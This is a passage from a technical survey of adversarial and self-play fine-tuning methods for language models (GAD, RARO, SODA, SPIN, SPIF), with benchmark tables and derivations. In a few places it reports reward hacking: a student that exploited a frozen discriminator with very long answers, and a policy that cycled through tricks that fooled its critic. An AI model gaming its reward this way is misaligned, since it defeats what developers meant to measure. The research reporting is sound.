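| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 / 50.6 / 52.1 | 49.5 / 49.1 / 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 / 47.6 / 48.1 | 46.6 / 47.4 / 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 / 49.7 / 50.3 | 47.6 / 48.4 / 49.5 |

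The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7 on the first test set, slightly less than the 14B student. SFT used the same teacher's answers as GAD, so a better teacher can't explain GAD's lead. Human annotators also preferred GAD's answers to the SFT models'.

Length may explain part of the lead. On the first test set, GAD made the answers 11 to 36% longer than before training, while SFT kept them close to the teacher's length. The scores are not corrected for length. Ye and colleagues also chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an acceptable length, which tends to inflate the reported result.

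The strongest evidence for updating the discriminator comes from comparing it with a frozen one. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator for two epochs against a fixed student, froze the discriminator, and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit it by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, around four times the teacher's average. When the discriminator was continually updated, no such collapse occurred during the run. The APO paper had predicted this failure but had not demonstrated it experimentally.

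GAD trains its reward model without human preference pairs, a setup that failed in APO's ablation. The two results are compatible because the models were used for different tasks. APO tested how well its reward model predicted human choices between two answers from another assistant. GAD's discriminator only has to rank eight answers from the current student by how closely they resemble the teacher's, and it is trained on fresh examples at every step. Training the student on these rankings makes its answers more like the teacher's, which improves them only to the extent that the teacher's are better.

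The balance between the student and the discriminator also matters. Skipping the discriminator's preparation lowered the 7B student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below SFT. Skipping the student's preparation lowered it to 49.7, because the discriminator could tell the two sources apart too easily. A larger discriminator didn't help, and it lowered the 3B student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

### Remembering earlier responses

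A discriminator that trains only on the latest responses can stop recognising older mistakes. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give the example of a student that moves from invented answers to unhelpful refusals. The discriminator then no longer trains on invented answers, and the student may return to them.

To solve this, they keep a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trains only on its new responses. The pool also changes the scores. With unlimited data, the best score for a response is, up to a constant for each prompt, the log of the ratio of its probability under the teacher to its probability under the distribution that supplies the rejected responses.

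Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The discriminator's best scores for A and B then differ by $\log 16$, about 2.77. If recent versions of the student gave each answer half the time and supply half of the student answers in the batch, the difference falls to 2.01. A still scores higher than B, but the discriminator reacts less to a sudden change in the student.

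Ma and colleagues compared the two versions on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with three language models as judges. The pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over standard GAD. In the one run for which they give detailed figures, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance six times with standard GAD and once with the pool.

Their results also serve as a replication of GAD, which beat SFT on average in all six comparisons. Its lead ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge. For Qwen2.5 7B, the lead was 1.9 points with one judge and almost zero with another.

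### A critic that can call a tie

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that replaces the numerical score with a written judgement. A critic receives an expert answer and a policy answer without being told which is which. It reasons in words, then labels one answer as the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy, and GRPO trains it on both tasks.

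The tie option addresses a weakness in the fixed ranking. As the policy's answers approach the expert's, a critic that must always choose has to guess, which makes the rewards random. In most of the experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for identifying the expert, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a wrong choice. Declaring a tie therefore gives it a higher average reward when its chance of being right is below 55%. The policy received 1 when the critic mistook its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. After about 150 training steps on mathematics problems, the critic declared a tie roughly 70% of the time.

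Cai and colleagues compared RARO with SFT and with three rounds of DPO that always used the expert's answer as the preferred one and the policy's as the rejected one, a method close to SPIN. They also ran reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. The tasks were the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the DeepMath collection of mathematics problems, and writing poems.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poems preferred to the human original, 7B model |
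|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | |

DPO did worse than SFT on all three tasks, and its Countdown score fell from 40.4% in the first round to 32.2% in the third. RARO also trains the policy to reason at length before it answers. The expert data contains only answers, and SFT and this form of DPO don't train the model to reason, so part of RARO's lead may come from the reasoning rather than the critic.

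The critic's task in the mathematics experiment was easier than judging an answer without help. The expert answers in DeepMath are known to be correct, so a critic that sees one next to the policy's answer can often just check whether the two match and call a tie if they do. This may work less well on tasks with many good answers, such as poetry, where RARO's rewards swung up and down during training, although the results, as judged by GPT-5, improved overall.

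Cai and colleagues also drew half of the critic's training comparisons from a store of all past answers. Without the store, the policy learned to cycle through a few tricks that had worked against the critic before, and accuracy for the 1.5B model on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Removing the tie option instead lowered accuracy to 38.6%, a smaller drop that could partly be noise, given standard errors of about two points.

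Sharing one model keeps the added training time moderate. Each RARO step took 15 to 32% longer than a step of reinforcement learning with a checker, though RARO also needed more steps.

### Limiting what the discriminator can learn

Other work uses the same basic design. *GLARE* (2026) applies it to predicting how meetings will continue, with a discriminator that ranks a positive response above fresh samples from the current model. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge alongside the policy on reference answers, and the only reward is the judge's probability that an answer is the reference.

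In all of these methods, the discriminator can use any difference between the two sources, including ones unrelated to quality, such as length or stock phrases. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) limits this by letting the developer choose which features the discriminator can use. This excludes irrelevant features that the developer thought to leave out, but also useful ones that the developer overlooked. The resulting score can guide reinforcement learning or pick the best of several responses without training the policy.

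*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a reward for answers that a program verifies as correct with a discriminator trained on human demonstrations. The discriminator covers qualities that are hard to specify in advance.

### Whether the second network is worth its cost

Training the 14B student with GAD took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a discriminator is unnecessary when the student is small. Their method samples one answer per prompt from the original student, fine-tunes the student briefly on the teacher's answers, and runs DPO with the teacher's answer as preferred and the sampled answer as rejected. This amounts to a single round of SPIN, except that the rejected answers come from the model before fine-tuning.

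SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average, using the same teacher and source of prompts. Training Qwen2.5 7B on eight GPUs took about 4 hours with SODA, compared with 40 with GAD. Using answers from a different family of models, or deliberately bad ones from GPT-4o mini, as the rejected answers lowered SODA's score by 0.9 to 2.2 points.

The lead over GAD is less certain than the time saved. Chen, Wang and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper, so GPT-4o scored the two methods' answers in separate evaluations. A small difference in sampling or in the version of GPT-4o could explain a lead of less than one point.

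SODA succeeds with a fixed ranking that always puts the teacher's answer first, whereas DPO did poorly in Cai and colleagues' experiments. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. In general conversation, GPT-5-Chat's answers are usually better than a small model's. On a mathematics problem, the model's answer may be just as correct as the expert's, and training against it then does harm. Chen, Wang and colleagues accept that their assumption that the teacher's answer is better weakens as students get stronger, and say it may fail at 72 billion parameters. Their results cover students of three to eight billion parameters and leave out the 14B model, which came closest to the teacher in the GAD experiments and would have been the hardest test of this assumption.

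## Self-play fine-tuning as imitation learning

SFT already raises the probability of the target responses. Training the model to tell them from its own responses is usually thought to help further because SFT uses only text that someone else wrote. When the model answers a question itself, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so after a mistake it has to continue from text unlike its training data. Comparing the targets with the model's own responses brings those mistakes into training.

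Robotics has the same problem with behaviour cloning, which copies an expert's recorded actions by supervised learning. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) points out that SFT is behaviour cloning for text, and restates a known bound. If the learner errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in situations the expert met, its mistakes over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. For 200 tokens and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 40 mistakes. If the expert corrects every step of the learner's own attempts during training, the bound falls to $T\epsilon$, or 0.2 mistakes.

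SPIN and APO meet only part of this condition. The model trains on its own outputs, but the target responses were written before training began, so they don't show how to continue from the model's partial answers. The bound therefore gives a reason to train on a model's own outputs but doesn't prove that SPIN reduces errors.

### Adversarial imitation

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) date from 2014. Training goes in a loop:

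1. The generator produces samples.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of real and generated samples, and estimates the probability $D$ that a given sample is real.
3. The generator changes so that its samples get a higher $D$.

For responses to a prompt, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(y\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

In the earlier example, where the target is A 80% of the time and the model gives A and B equally often, $D^*$ is 0.62 for A and 0.29 for B. The log-odds are 0.47 and −0.92, which are the logs of the ratios 0.8/0.5 and 0.2/0.5. A good discriminator therefore measures how much more often the expert gives an answer than the model does. Once the two distributions match, $D^*$ is one half everywhere and gives the generator no further training signal.

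Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from 2016, applies the generator and discriminator setup of generative adversarial networks to behaviour. The expert's recorded actions are the real samples, the policy is the generator, and the discriminator's score is the reward for reinforcement learning. For a language model, an action is the next token and the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, though most work on language models scores only the finished response.

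| | Expert | Discriminator | Generator | How the generator changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | the recorded demonstrator | a separate classifier | the policy | reinforcement learning on the classifier's score |
| SPIN | the author of the targets | the policy in training, through its implicit reward | the frozen model from the previous round | the trained discriminator's weights replace its own |
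| APO | GPT-4, which wrote the golden answers | the reward model, which also fits human comparisons | the policy | rejection sampling, RRHF or DPO on the scores |

SPIN keeps the generator fixed while the discriminator trains, which avoids the competing updates that make GANs unstable. The drawback is that the same model both scores and generates responses, so SPIN can raise a response's score only by making the response more probable. APO has a separate reward model, which can learn to score a good answer highly before the policy can generate it.

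### Forward and reverse KL

If a policy can represent any distribution, SFT and adversarial imitation both end at the distribution of the targets. If it can't, their results can differ, because the KL divergence between the policy and the targets can be minimised in either direction. SFT minimises the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over targets and becomes large when the model gives a target little probability. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$, averages over the model's responses and becomes large when the model writes things that the targets never contain.

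Suppose a prompt asks for a European capital and its country. The target is "Paris, France" 60% of the time and "Rome, Italy" 40%, but the model is so simple that it has to choose the city and the country independently.

| Answer | Targets | Best model under forward KL | Best model under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, France | 60% | 36% | 100% |
| Rome, Italy | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| Paris, Italy | 0% | 24% | 0% |
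| Rome, France | 0% | 24% | 0% |

Under forward KL, the model outputs Paris 60% of the time and France 60% of the time. It covers both targets but pairs them wrongly in 48% of its answers. Under reverse KL, any wrong pairing incurs an infinite penalty, so the model always outputs the more common target, and its answers are correct but identical. Real language models can easily match capitals to countries, but a milder version of this trade-off between variety and accuracy arises in long answers.

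*How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from reverse KL, derives a loss closely related to SPIN's, and credits its gains in mathematics and coding partly to reverse KL's concentrating effect. But the derivation solves the reverse-KL problem exactly, for a policy that can represent any distribution. Such a policy matches the targets under either direction of KL, so the derivation does not show that SPIN gains the accuracy of reverse KL.

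SPIN's loss resembles forward KL. As explained earlier, the first step of each round is on average an SFT step, so a round can leave the model unchanged only if SFT would too. In the capitals example, with a coefficient of 1 and a model that starts at even odds for each word, exact rounds of SPIN raise the share of Paris to 57%, then 59%, approaching SFT's 60%. Wrong pairings stay at about 48%. A model that always answered "Paris, France" wouldn't keep doing so, because the targets that name Rome would move it away from that answer. The same argument applies to the logistic loss from Xiao and colleagues.

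This holds for repeated rounds with unlimited data. Real runs may still concentrate probability more than SFT does, but better test scores alone don't show that they do.

Xiao and colleagues' method, generalised self-imitation learning (GSIL), classifies each response separately, pushing the implicit reward of the target response above zero and that of the model's own response below it. SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards. In their runs, the targets' implicit reward fell below zero under SPIN but stayed positive under GSIL. After one round of training from the same SFT model, GSIL with the logistic loss scored 31.8 on GSM8K against SPIN's 28.6, and 6.89 against 6.47 on MT-Bench. On the coding test HumanEval it scored 36.6 against 31.7, a difference of eight problems out of 164. The targets were the preferred responses from a preference dataset, so preference labels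 affected these results through the choice of data.

### The 2026 analysis

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, puts SPIN and its relatives into one formula:

$$\max_r\,\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[h\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)-\psi(r)\Big].$$

The reward player $r$ is trained to score targets above the policy's responses, and the policy is trained to close the gap. The function $h$ sets the shape of the loss, and $\psi$ penalises or limits the scores. Together they determine the divergence. A linear $h$ with scores capped at $R_{\max}$ gives total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the example with A and B, it is 0.3. The logistic $h$ gives SPIN, for which they prove that the KL divergence shrinks, as described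 earlier. This is the forward KL divergence, the same one SFT minimises, although their lemma calls it the reverse.

Their main theorem bounds the duality gap, which measures how much the players could still gain if each responded perfectly to the other's average play. After $K$ rounds the gap is at most a constant times $R_{\max}^2/\sqrt{K}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The theorem requires a linear $h$, bounded scores and an extra penalty on changes in the reward, so it doesn't cover SPIN as people run it. It also applies to the average of all the policies, whereas developers keep the last one. Because the gap is measured in units of reward, capping the scores reduces it partly by changing the scale.

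Still, the theorem suggests bounding the scores, and Li, Zhang and colleagues do this in a new method called self-play imitation fine-tuning (SPIF). Its penalty is the average squared score, which corresponds to a chi-squared divergence between the targets and an even mixture of targets and model responses. The best score is then

$$r^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)+\pi(y\mid x)},$$

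which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. With $c=2$, answer A gets 0.12 and B gets −0.21. A log-ratio, by contrast, grows without limit for a target that the model almost never writes.

In practice SPIF is a regression that pulls the implicit reward of each target towards $1/c$ and that of each model response towards $-1/c$. A further term penalises any change in log-probability. The experiments set the implicit reward's coefficient to 0.001, so reaching an implicit reward of 0.5 would require raising a target's log-probability by 500. For a single target, the penalty would limit the rise to 1 or less. Removing the penalty lowered the HellaSwag score by 1.9 points but lowered each of the other three test scores by less than half a point, so the small learning rate probably also limited how far the policy moved.

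Li, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat examples, with five random seeds. The table gives averages over ARC, MMLU, HellaSwag and Winogrande. SPACE is another method derived from SPIN.

| Model | Before training | SFT | SPIN, round 3 | SPACE, round 3 | SPIF, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
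| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIF leads on all three models, though by less than a point over SFT on the largest. SFT and SPIN score within 0.2 points of each other on all three models, as one would expect if both approach the same distribution. SPIN did better than SFT on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its answer: 86.3 against 85.7 for Qwen3-4B and 39.1 against 36.9 for Mistral-7B. SPIF scored 88.6 and 40.4 on the same two models.

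SPIF also trained more steadily than SPIN. SPIN's gradient norm started near 10,000 and fell to about 0.0001, while SPIF's stayed roughly between 10 and 100.

### Inferring a reward from the targets

Inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) look for the reward whose best policy, under a KL penalty towards a reference policy, gives the targets the highest likelihood. They prove that this is equivalent to a game in which the reward rises on targets and falls on the policy's own samples. The contrast between targets and the model's own samples, which SPIN takes from game theory, therefore also follows from maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT.

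They illustrate the benefit with three possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and a dataset that contains only the third. SFT moves all the probability to that answer. If rewards can't exceed $R$, the inverse method gives it probability $e^{R/\beta}/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, which is 79% when $R/\beta$ is 2, and leaves about 11% for each of the others. The reference policy and the limit on the reward protect what the model had already learned, and learning to tell targets from samples plays no part in this.

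Reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT) trains a separate reward model and needs to contrast target responses with the policy's samples, because otherwise the model could raise every score. Implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT) instead uses the policy's own probabilities, which sum to one, so raising a target's probability already lowers the probability of other responses. With fresh samples and the gradient as derived, the contrast in IRFT adds only noise to SFT. Any advantage over SFT must come from how the logistic loss weights the pairs and from samples that are no longer fresh.

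IRFT includes SPIN as the case with one batch of generated responses per training run, and can also regenerate more often. Starting from zephyr-7b-sft-full, which averaged 59.48 on the leaderboard in their tests, two epochs of training gave these results:

| Times the model generated new responses | Average |
|---|---|
| 1 (SPIN) | 60.32 |
| 5 | 60.71 |
| 8 | 59.85 |

After two more epochs the averages were 61.02, 61.03 and 60.25, so five generations per two epochs no longer scored meaningfully higher than ordinary SPIN. The lower scores with eight generations may be because fresher samples bring the method closer to SFT, but each setting was run only once, so differences this small could be noise. On a 1.4-billion-parameter model, SFT, SPIN and IRFT all averaged between 37.2 and 37.7.

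Sun and van der Schaar use a separate discriminator, as GAIL does, and take its log-odds as the reward. Maximising this reward minimises reverse KL, because the reward is averaged over responses that the policy generates. They worry that the discriminator will learn style instead of quality, since GPT-4 wrote their target responses and a much smaller model wrote the others.

They tested this by training GPT-2 to give harmless replies. Each reward model picked the best of $N$ answers from the SFT model, and an independent reward model scored the chosen answer. The SFT model's ordinary answers scored 1.785.

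| Preferred against rejected responses in reward training | Best of 2 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets against the SFT model's responses | 1.66 | 1.31 |
| Targets against the initial model's responses | 1.69 | 1.33 |
| SFT model's responses against the initial model's | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Human preference pairs | 1.86 | 2.06 |

A reward model trained on targets paired with the SFT model's own responses, as in SPIN and APO, chose worse answers when given more candidates. Comparing the SFT model with its own earlier version worked much better. The two versions write in a similar style, so they differ mostly in what the model learned from the targets, and the reward pushes that change further. The result fits APO's ablation without human comparisons, though the experiment used GPT-2, a very small model, and kept the discriminator fixed as the policy changed.

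In the same experiment, three rounds of SPIN scored 1.75, 1.75 and 1.77, slightly above the targets' 1.70 and slightly below SFT. The comparison favours the reward model, because best-of-50 generates fifty answers for each one it returns, while SPIN generates only one.

### Where the accounts agree

All four papers describe the ideal discriminator's score as a log-ratio between the targets' distribution and the model's, or as a bounded version of it. They differ over which divergence results:

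| Objective | Divergence it minimises |
|---|---|
| SFT | forward KL |
| SPIN with the linear loss | total variation, if the scores are bounded |
| SPIN with the logistic loss | forward KL, in exact rounds with a coefficient of at least 1 |
| SPIF | chi-squared, against an even mixture of targets and model responses |
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon, a symmetric relative of KL |
| Reinforcement learning on a discriminator's log-odds | reverse KL |

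APO doesn't fit any row, because the human comparisons in its reward model's loss keep the policy from pure imitation.

They also disagree about the goal. For Li, Zhang and colleagues, self-play ends when the model matches the targets, while Sun and van der Schaar want a reward that can improve the model beyond that point.

### An implicit or a separate reward

An implicit reward needs less memory than an explicit one. Li, Li and colleagues estimate that IRFT needs as much memory as SFT and takes the time of one SFT run plus generation. Their estimate leaves out the reference policy, so it holds only if the developer computes the reference log-probabilities beforehand and then unloads the reference policy. RFT needs memory for a second model and takes about two SFT runs plus generation. It needs less if the reward model is smaller or is an extra output layer on a network that is already loaded.

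An implicit reward and a separate reward model also require different precautions to keep training stable. With an implicit reward, the developer should log the rewards for the target response and the model's own response separately, not just the gap between them, to notice if the targets become less probable. A separate reward model needs regular updates, and its training data should preferably include some human comparisons or responses from related models.

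A separate reward model is easier to use after training because it can rank several answers to a new prompt with one pass over each. The implicit reward can also rank answers, but it requires a pass through both the trained model and the reference. Sun and van der Schaar tried this with the log-ratio between their SFT and initial models. The best of 50 answers ranked this way scored 2.38, compared with 2.33 for the separate reward model, a difference well within the error bars. The log-ratio took about three times the memory.

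The implicit reward is the better starting point for a developer who has a target response for every prompt and wants only to improve the policy, because it avoids training a second network. The second network is worth training when many prompts have no target, when human comparisons already exist, or when the finished product will choose among several answers.

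## Why later rounds lose their training signal

SPIN's loss can stop being useful after a round or two even if every target response is better than the model's own. Most evidence of a problem comes from papers that ran SPIN as a baseline for another method.

### The record after the first round

Ji and colleagues ran three rounds of SPIN for comparison with SPAC. They started from mistral-7b-sft-beta and used only the preferred responses from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, as targets. They used Chen and colleagues' hyperparameters and trained each round on a different third of about 60,000 prompts.

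| Test | Before | SPIN, round 1 | SPIN, round 2 | SPIN, round 3 | SPAC, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 58.11 | 59.98 | 58.87 | 57.59 | 65.10 |
| HellaSwag | 82.15 | 82.48 | 81.58 | 81.72 | 85.09 |
| MMLU | 59.78 | 58.87 | 59.33 | 57.75 | 60.18 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.03 | 57.66 | 54.49 | 53.97 | 55.78 |
| Winogrande | 77.90 | 78.14 | 78.45 | 77.51 | 79.79 |
| GSM8K | 39.65 | 38.97 | 41.24 | 34.87 | 40.86 |
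| Average | 60.10 | 62.68 | 62.34 | 60.57 | 64.47 |

All six benchmark scores were lower after SPIN's third round than after its first. Excluding TruthfulQA, the final model's average score was lower than the starting model's. Every round used new prompts, so overfitting to repeated prompts can't explain the decline. SPAC's scores rose in each round, but its loss includes GPT-4's preference labels, so a developer without such labels can't use it to fix the problem. Each method was run with a single random seed.

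*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, two later papers by largely the same team, ran SPIN for five rounds on UltraChat targets. Each averages scores over ten tests, but the two sets of tests differ, so only the changes along a row are comparable.

| Source and starting model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
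| Wang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Wang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Mistral-7B | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |

The averages fluctuate more than they fall, and some of the fluctuation is noise. After two rounds on Mistral-7B, SPIN scored 32.85 on GSM8K in one paper and 39.67 in the other, from the same starting score of 37.68. The third-round Zephyr scores are identical in both papers on all eight tests they share, while the scores for the rounds before and after differ, so at least one row probably mixes results from separate runs. The evidence supports the conclusion that SPIN stops improving reliably after one to three rounds, but it doesn't support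 strong conclusions from any single drop.

### When the two halves of the loss cancel

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* explains the instability with a limiting case. Suppose the model's response $y'$ is the same text as the target $y$. The margin in SPIN's loss is then

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} = 0,$$

whatever the policy does, and the loss is always $\log 2$.

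Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Canada, both responses are "Ottawa", and the model gives that answer 37% of the time. The loss on this pair is 0.693 whether training raises that probability to 90% or lowers it to 1%. Every policy is optimal for this pair, so its loss does nothing to preserve the correct answer as other pairs change the model's weights.

Exact copies are most likely when answers are short, as spreadsheet formulas are. Xie notes that SPIN also penalises correct formulas written differently from the target, which gives the model contradictory gradients.

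For long answers, the argument supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws, because two sources can have the same distribution and still almost never produce the same text. When the distributions match, the unchanged policy is the only optimum under the logistic loss with unlimited data, as Chen and colleagues' theorem implies. For instance, if the targets and the model both give answers A and B half the time, a new policy that gave A a margin of 2 over B would raise the average loss from 0.693 to 0.910.

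Once the distributions match, the upward pull on the targets and the downward push on the model's responses cancel on average, but not within a batch of 64 pairs, so the gradient from this limited sample is noise. RMSProp, the optimiser in these experiments, makes this worse because its rescaling lets a weak and noisy gradient move the weights about as far as a strong and consistent one.

A developer can detect this by keeping some pairs out of training. If the signal has gone, the loss on these held-out pairs stays near 0.693 for the whole round, and the target has the higher implicit reward in only about half of them. The training loss can still fall, because the model can memorise which text in each training pair was the target.

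### Stalling a long way from the targets

Other measurements suggest that real runs often stop improving well before the distributions match. In *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization*, Yang, Le and colleagues (2025) compared the log-probabilities of responses from successive rounds of SPIN on Zephyr-7B. The log-probabilities barely changed after the first round, even though they were still far from those of the target responses.

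Every margin in SPIN's loss is zero at the start of a round, however different the raw probabilities are. Yang and colleagues' explanation for the stall, that a large initial margin between targets and responses leaves little loss to reduce, therefore can't be right as stated. But margins can grow very quickly during a round. A margin of 5 cuts a pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.007. With a coefficient of 0.1, reaching that margin takes a combined change of 50 in the two log-probabilities, which is about 10% in the probability of each token when spread over two responses of 250 tokens each. If the two sources differ in style, the model can separate nearly all the pairs with changes this small, and the training signal fades before the content of its answers has improved.

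The logs here look like the opposite of cancellation. The loss drops towards zero early in the round, and the target has the higher reward in almost every pair, including held-out pairs. But new samples from the model look much like the old ones.

Their remedy adds trainable noise to the reference policy's predictions for rejected responses. Training adjusts the noise to lower the reference probability of those responses, which shrinks the margin and restores some of the gradient. A penalty limits the noise's variance. On Zephyr-7B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's responses to the baseline's by 29.4 percentage points. The method also uses an evaluation model to relabel the pairs, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

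### Reward without probability

The implicit reward measures change since the previous round, but when the model writes, only the current probability matters. Suppose a round changes two responses as follows, with a coefficient of 0.1:

| | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.208 |
| Model's response | 60% | 50% | −0.018 |

The training objective scores the target above the rejected response, but the model would still generate the target only about once in 125 attempts and the rejected response half the time.

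According to *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, in nearly half of the training examples in SPIN's second round on Zephyr-7B, the target had a higher reward than the model's own response but a lower log-probability. A developer can detect this by logging raw log-probabilities next to the rewards.

The mismatch slows SPIN but needn't stop it. The reference policy resets after each round and the gains multiply across rounds, so two more eightfold increases would take the target in the table from 0.8% to 51%. The mismatch becomes an obstacle when training stalls before then.

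Nor is a lower log-probability for the targets always a fault. Averaged over many responses to a prompt, the difference between the targets' log-probability and that of the model's own samples is

$$H(\pi) - H(p_{\text{data}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are. If the model's responses are as varied as the targets, this is negative until the two distributions match, and then it is zero. A perfect imitator would therefore find the targets exactly as likely as its own responses. Length matters as well, because longer texts have lower log-probabilities.

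### When the target loses probability too

A loss that depends only on the gap between preferred and rejected responses can fall while the preferred responses become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The lost probability goes to other responses, and the damage depends on which ones.

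*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows what this looks like in a log. It records average log-probabilities while GPT-2 Medium trained with DPO on 100 pairs:

| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap alone would suggest that training was going well. A thousand epochs is far more than anyone would use on a real model, but the pattern also appears in ordinary runs. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, found that the preferred response's reward under DPO rose briefly and then declined. SPIN should show the same pattern, because each round begins with what is on average an SFT step. Wang and colleagues, like Xiao and colleagues before them, found that the targets' implicit reward fell during SPIN's first round while the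 margin grew.

The cause is easiest to see with one-word answers. A language model turns the prompt into a vector and scores each possible next token by how well the token's own vector lines up with it. Imagine that these vectors have a single dimension, running from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To prefer "No" over "Never", training moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the difference between them, which is +1. That is also the direction of "Yes". Moving it by two units changes the probabilities like this:

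| Answer | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 85% | −2 | 13.5% |
| Never (rejected) | 5% | −4 | 0.1% |
| Yes | 10% | +2 | 86.4% |

The pair's loss has fallen because "No" went from 17 times as likely as "Never" to about 126 times as likely, even though the model now outputs "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. In a larger experiment, they tried to use preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

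Their analysis predicts more displacement when the two responses are similar in the model's internal representation. They measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_k h^-_k \Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^+_k \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the model's hidden vectors at each position of the preferred and the rejected response. Removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the loss of refusals better than adding an SFT term to the loss did. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise connects displacement to pairs that the model can hardly tell apart.

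As the model learns to imitate the targets, its responses should become more similar to them, which should make displacement worse in later rounds of SPIN. This is a prediction from the theory, and nobody has yet measured CHES scores across rounds of SPIN.

The lost probability can also go to responses outside the data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes "squeezing", in which this probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about, and "valley collapse", in which training disproportionately lowers the probability of already unlikely responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) treats the problem as one of regularisation and looks for replacements for the KL penalty that keep the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses from both falling to zero.

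### SPACE: a separate score for each response

SPACE classifies each response separately instead of comparing two responses. It uses noise-contrastive estimation, a 2010 method that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell samples from that distribution apart from samples from a known noise source. In SPACE, the noise samples are the previous model's outputs.

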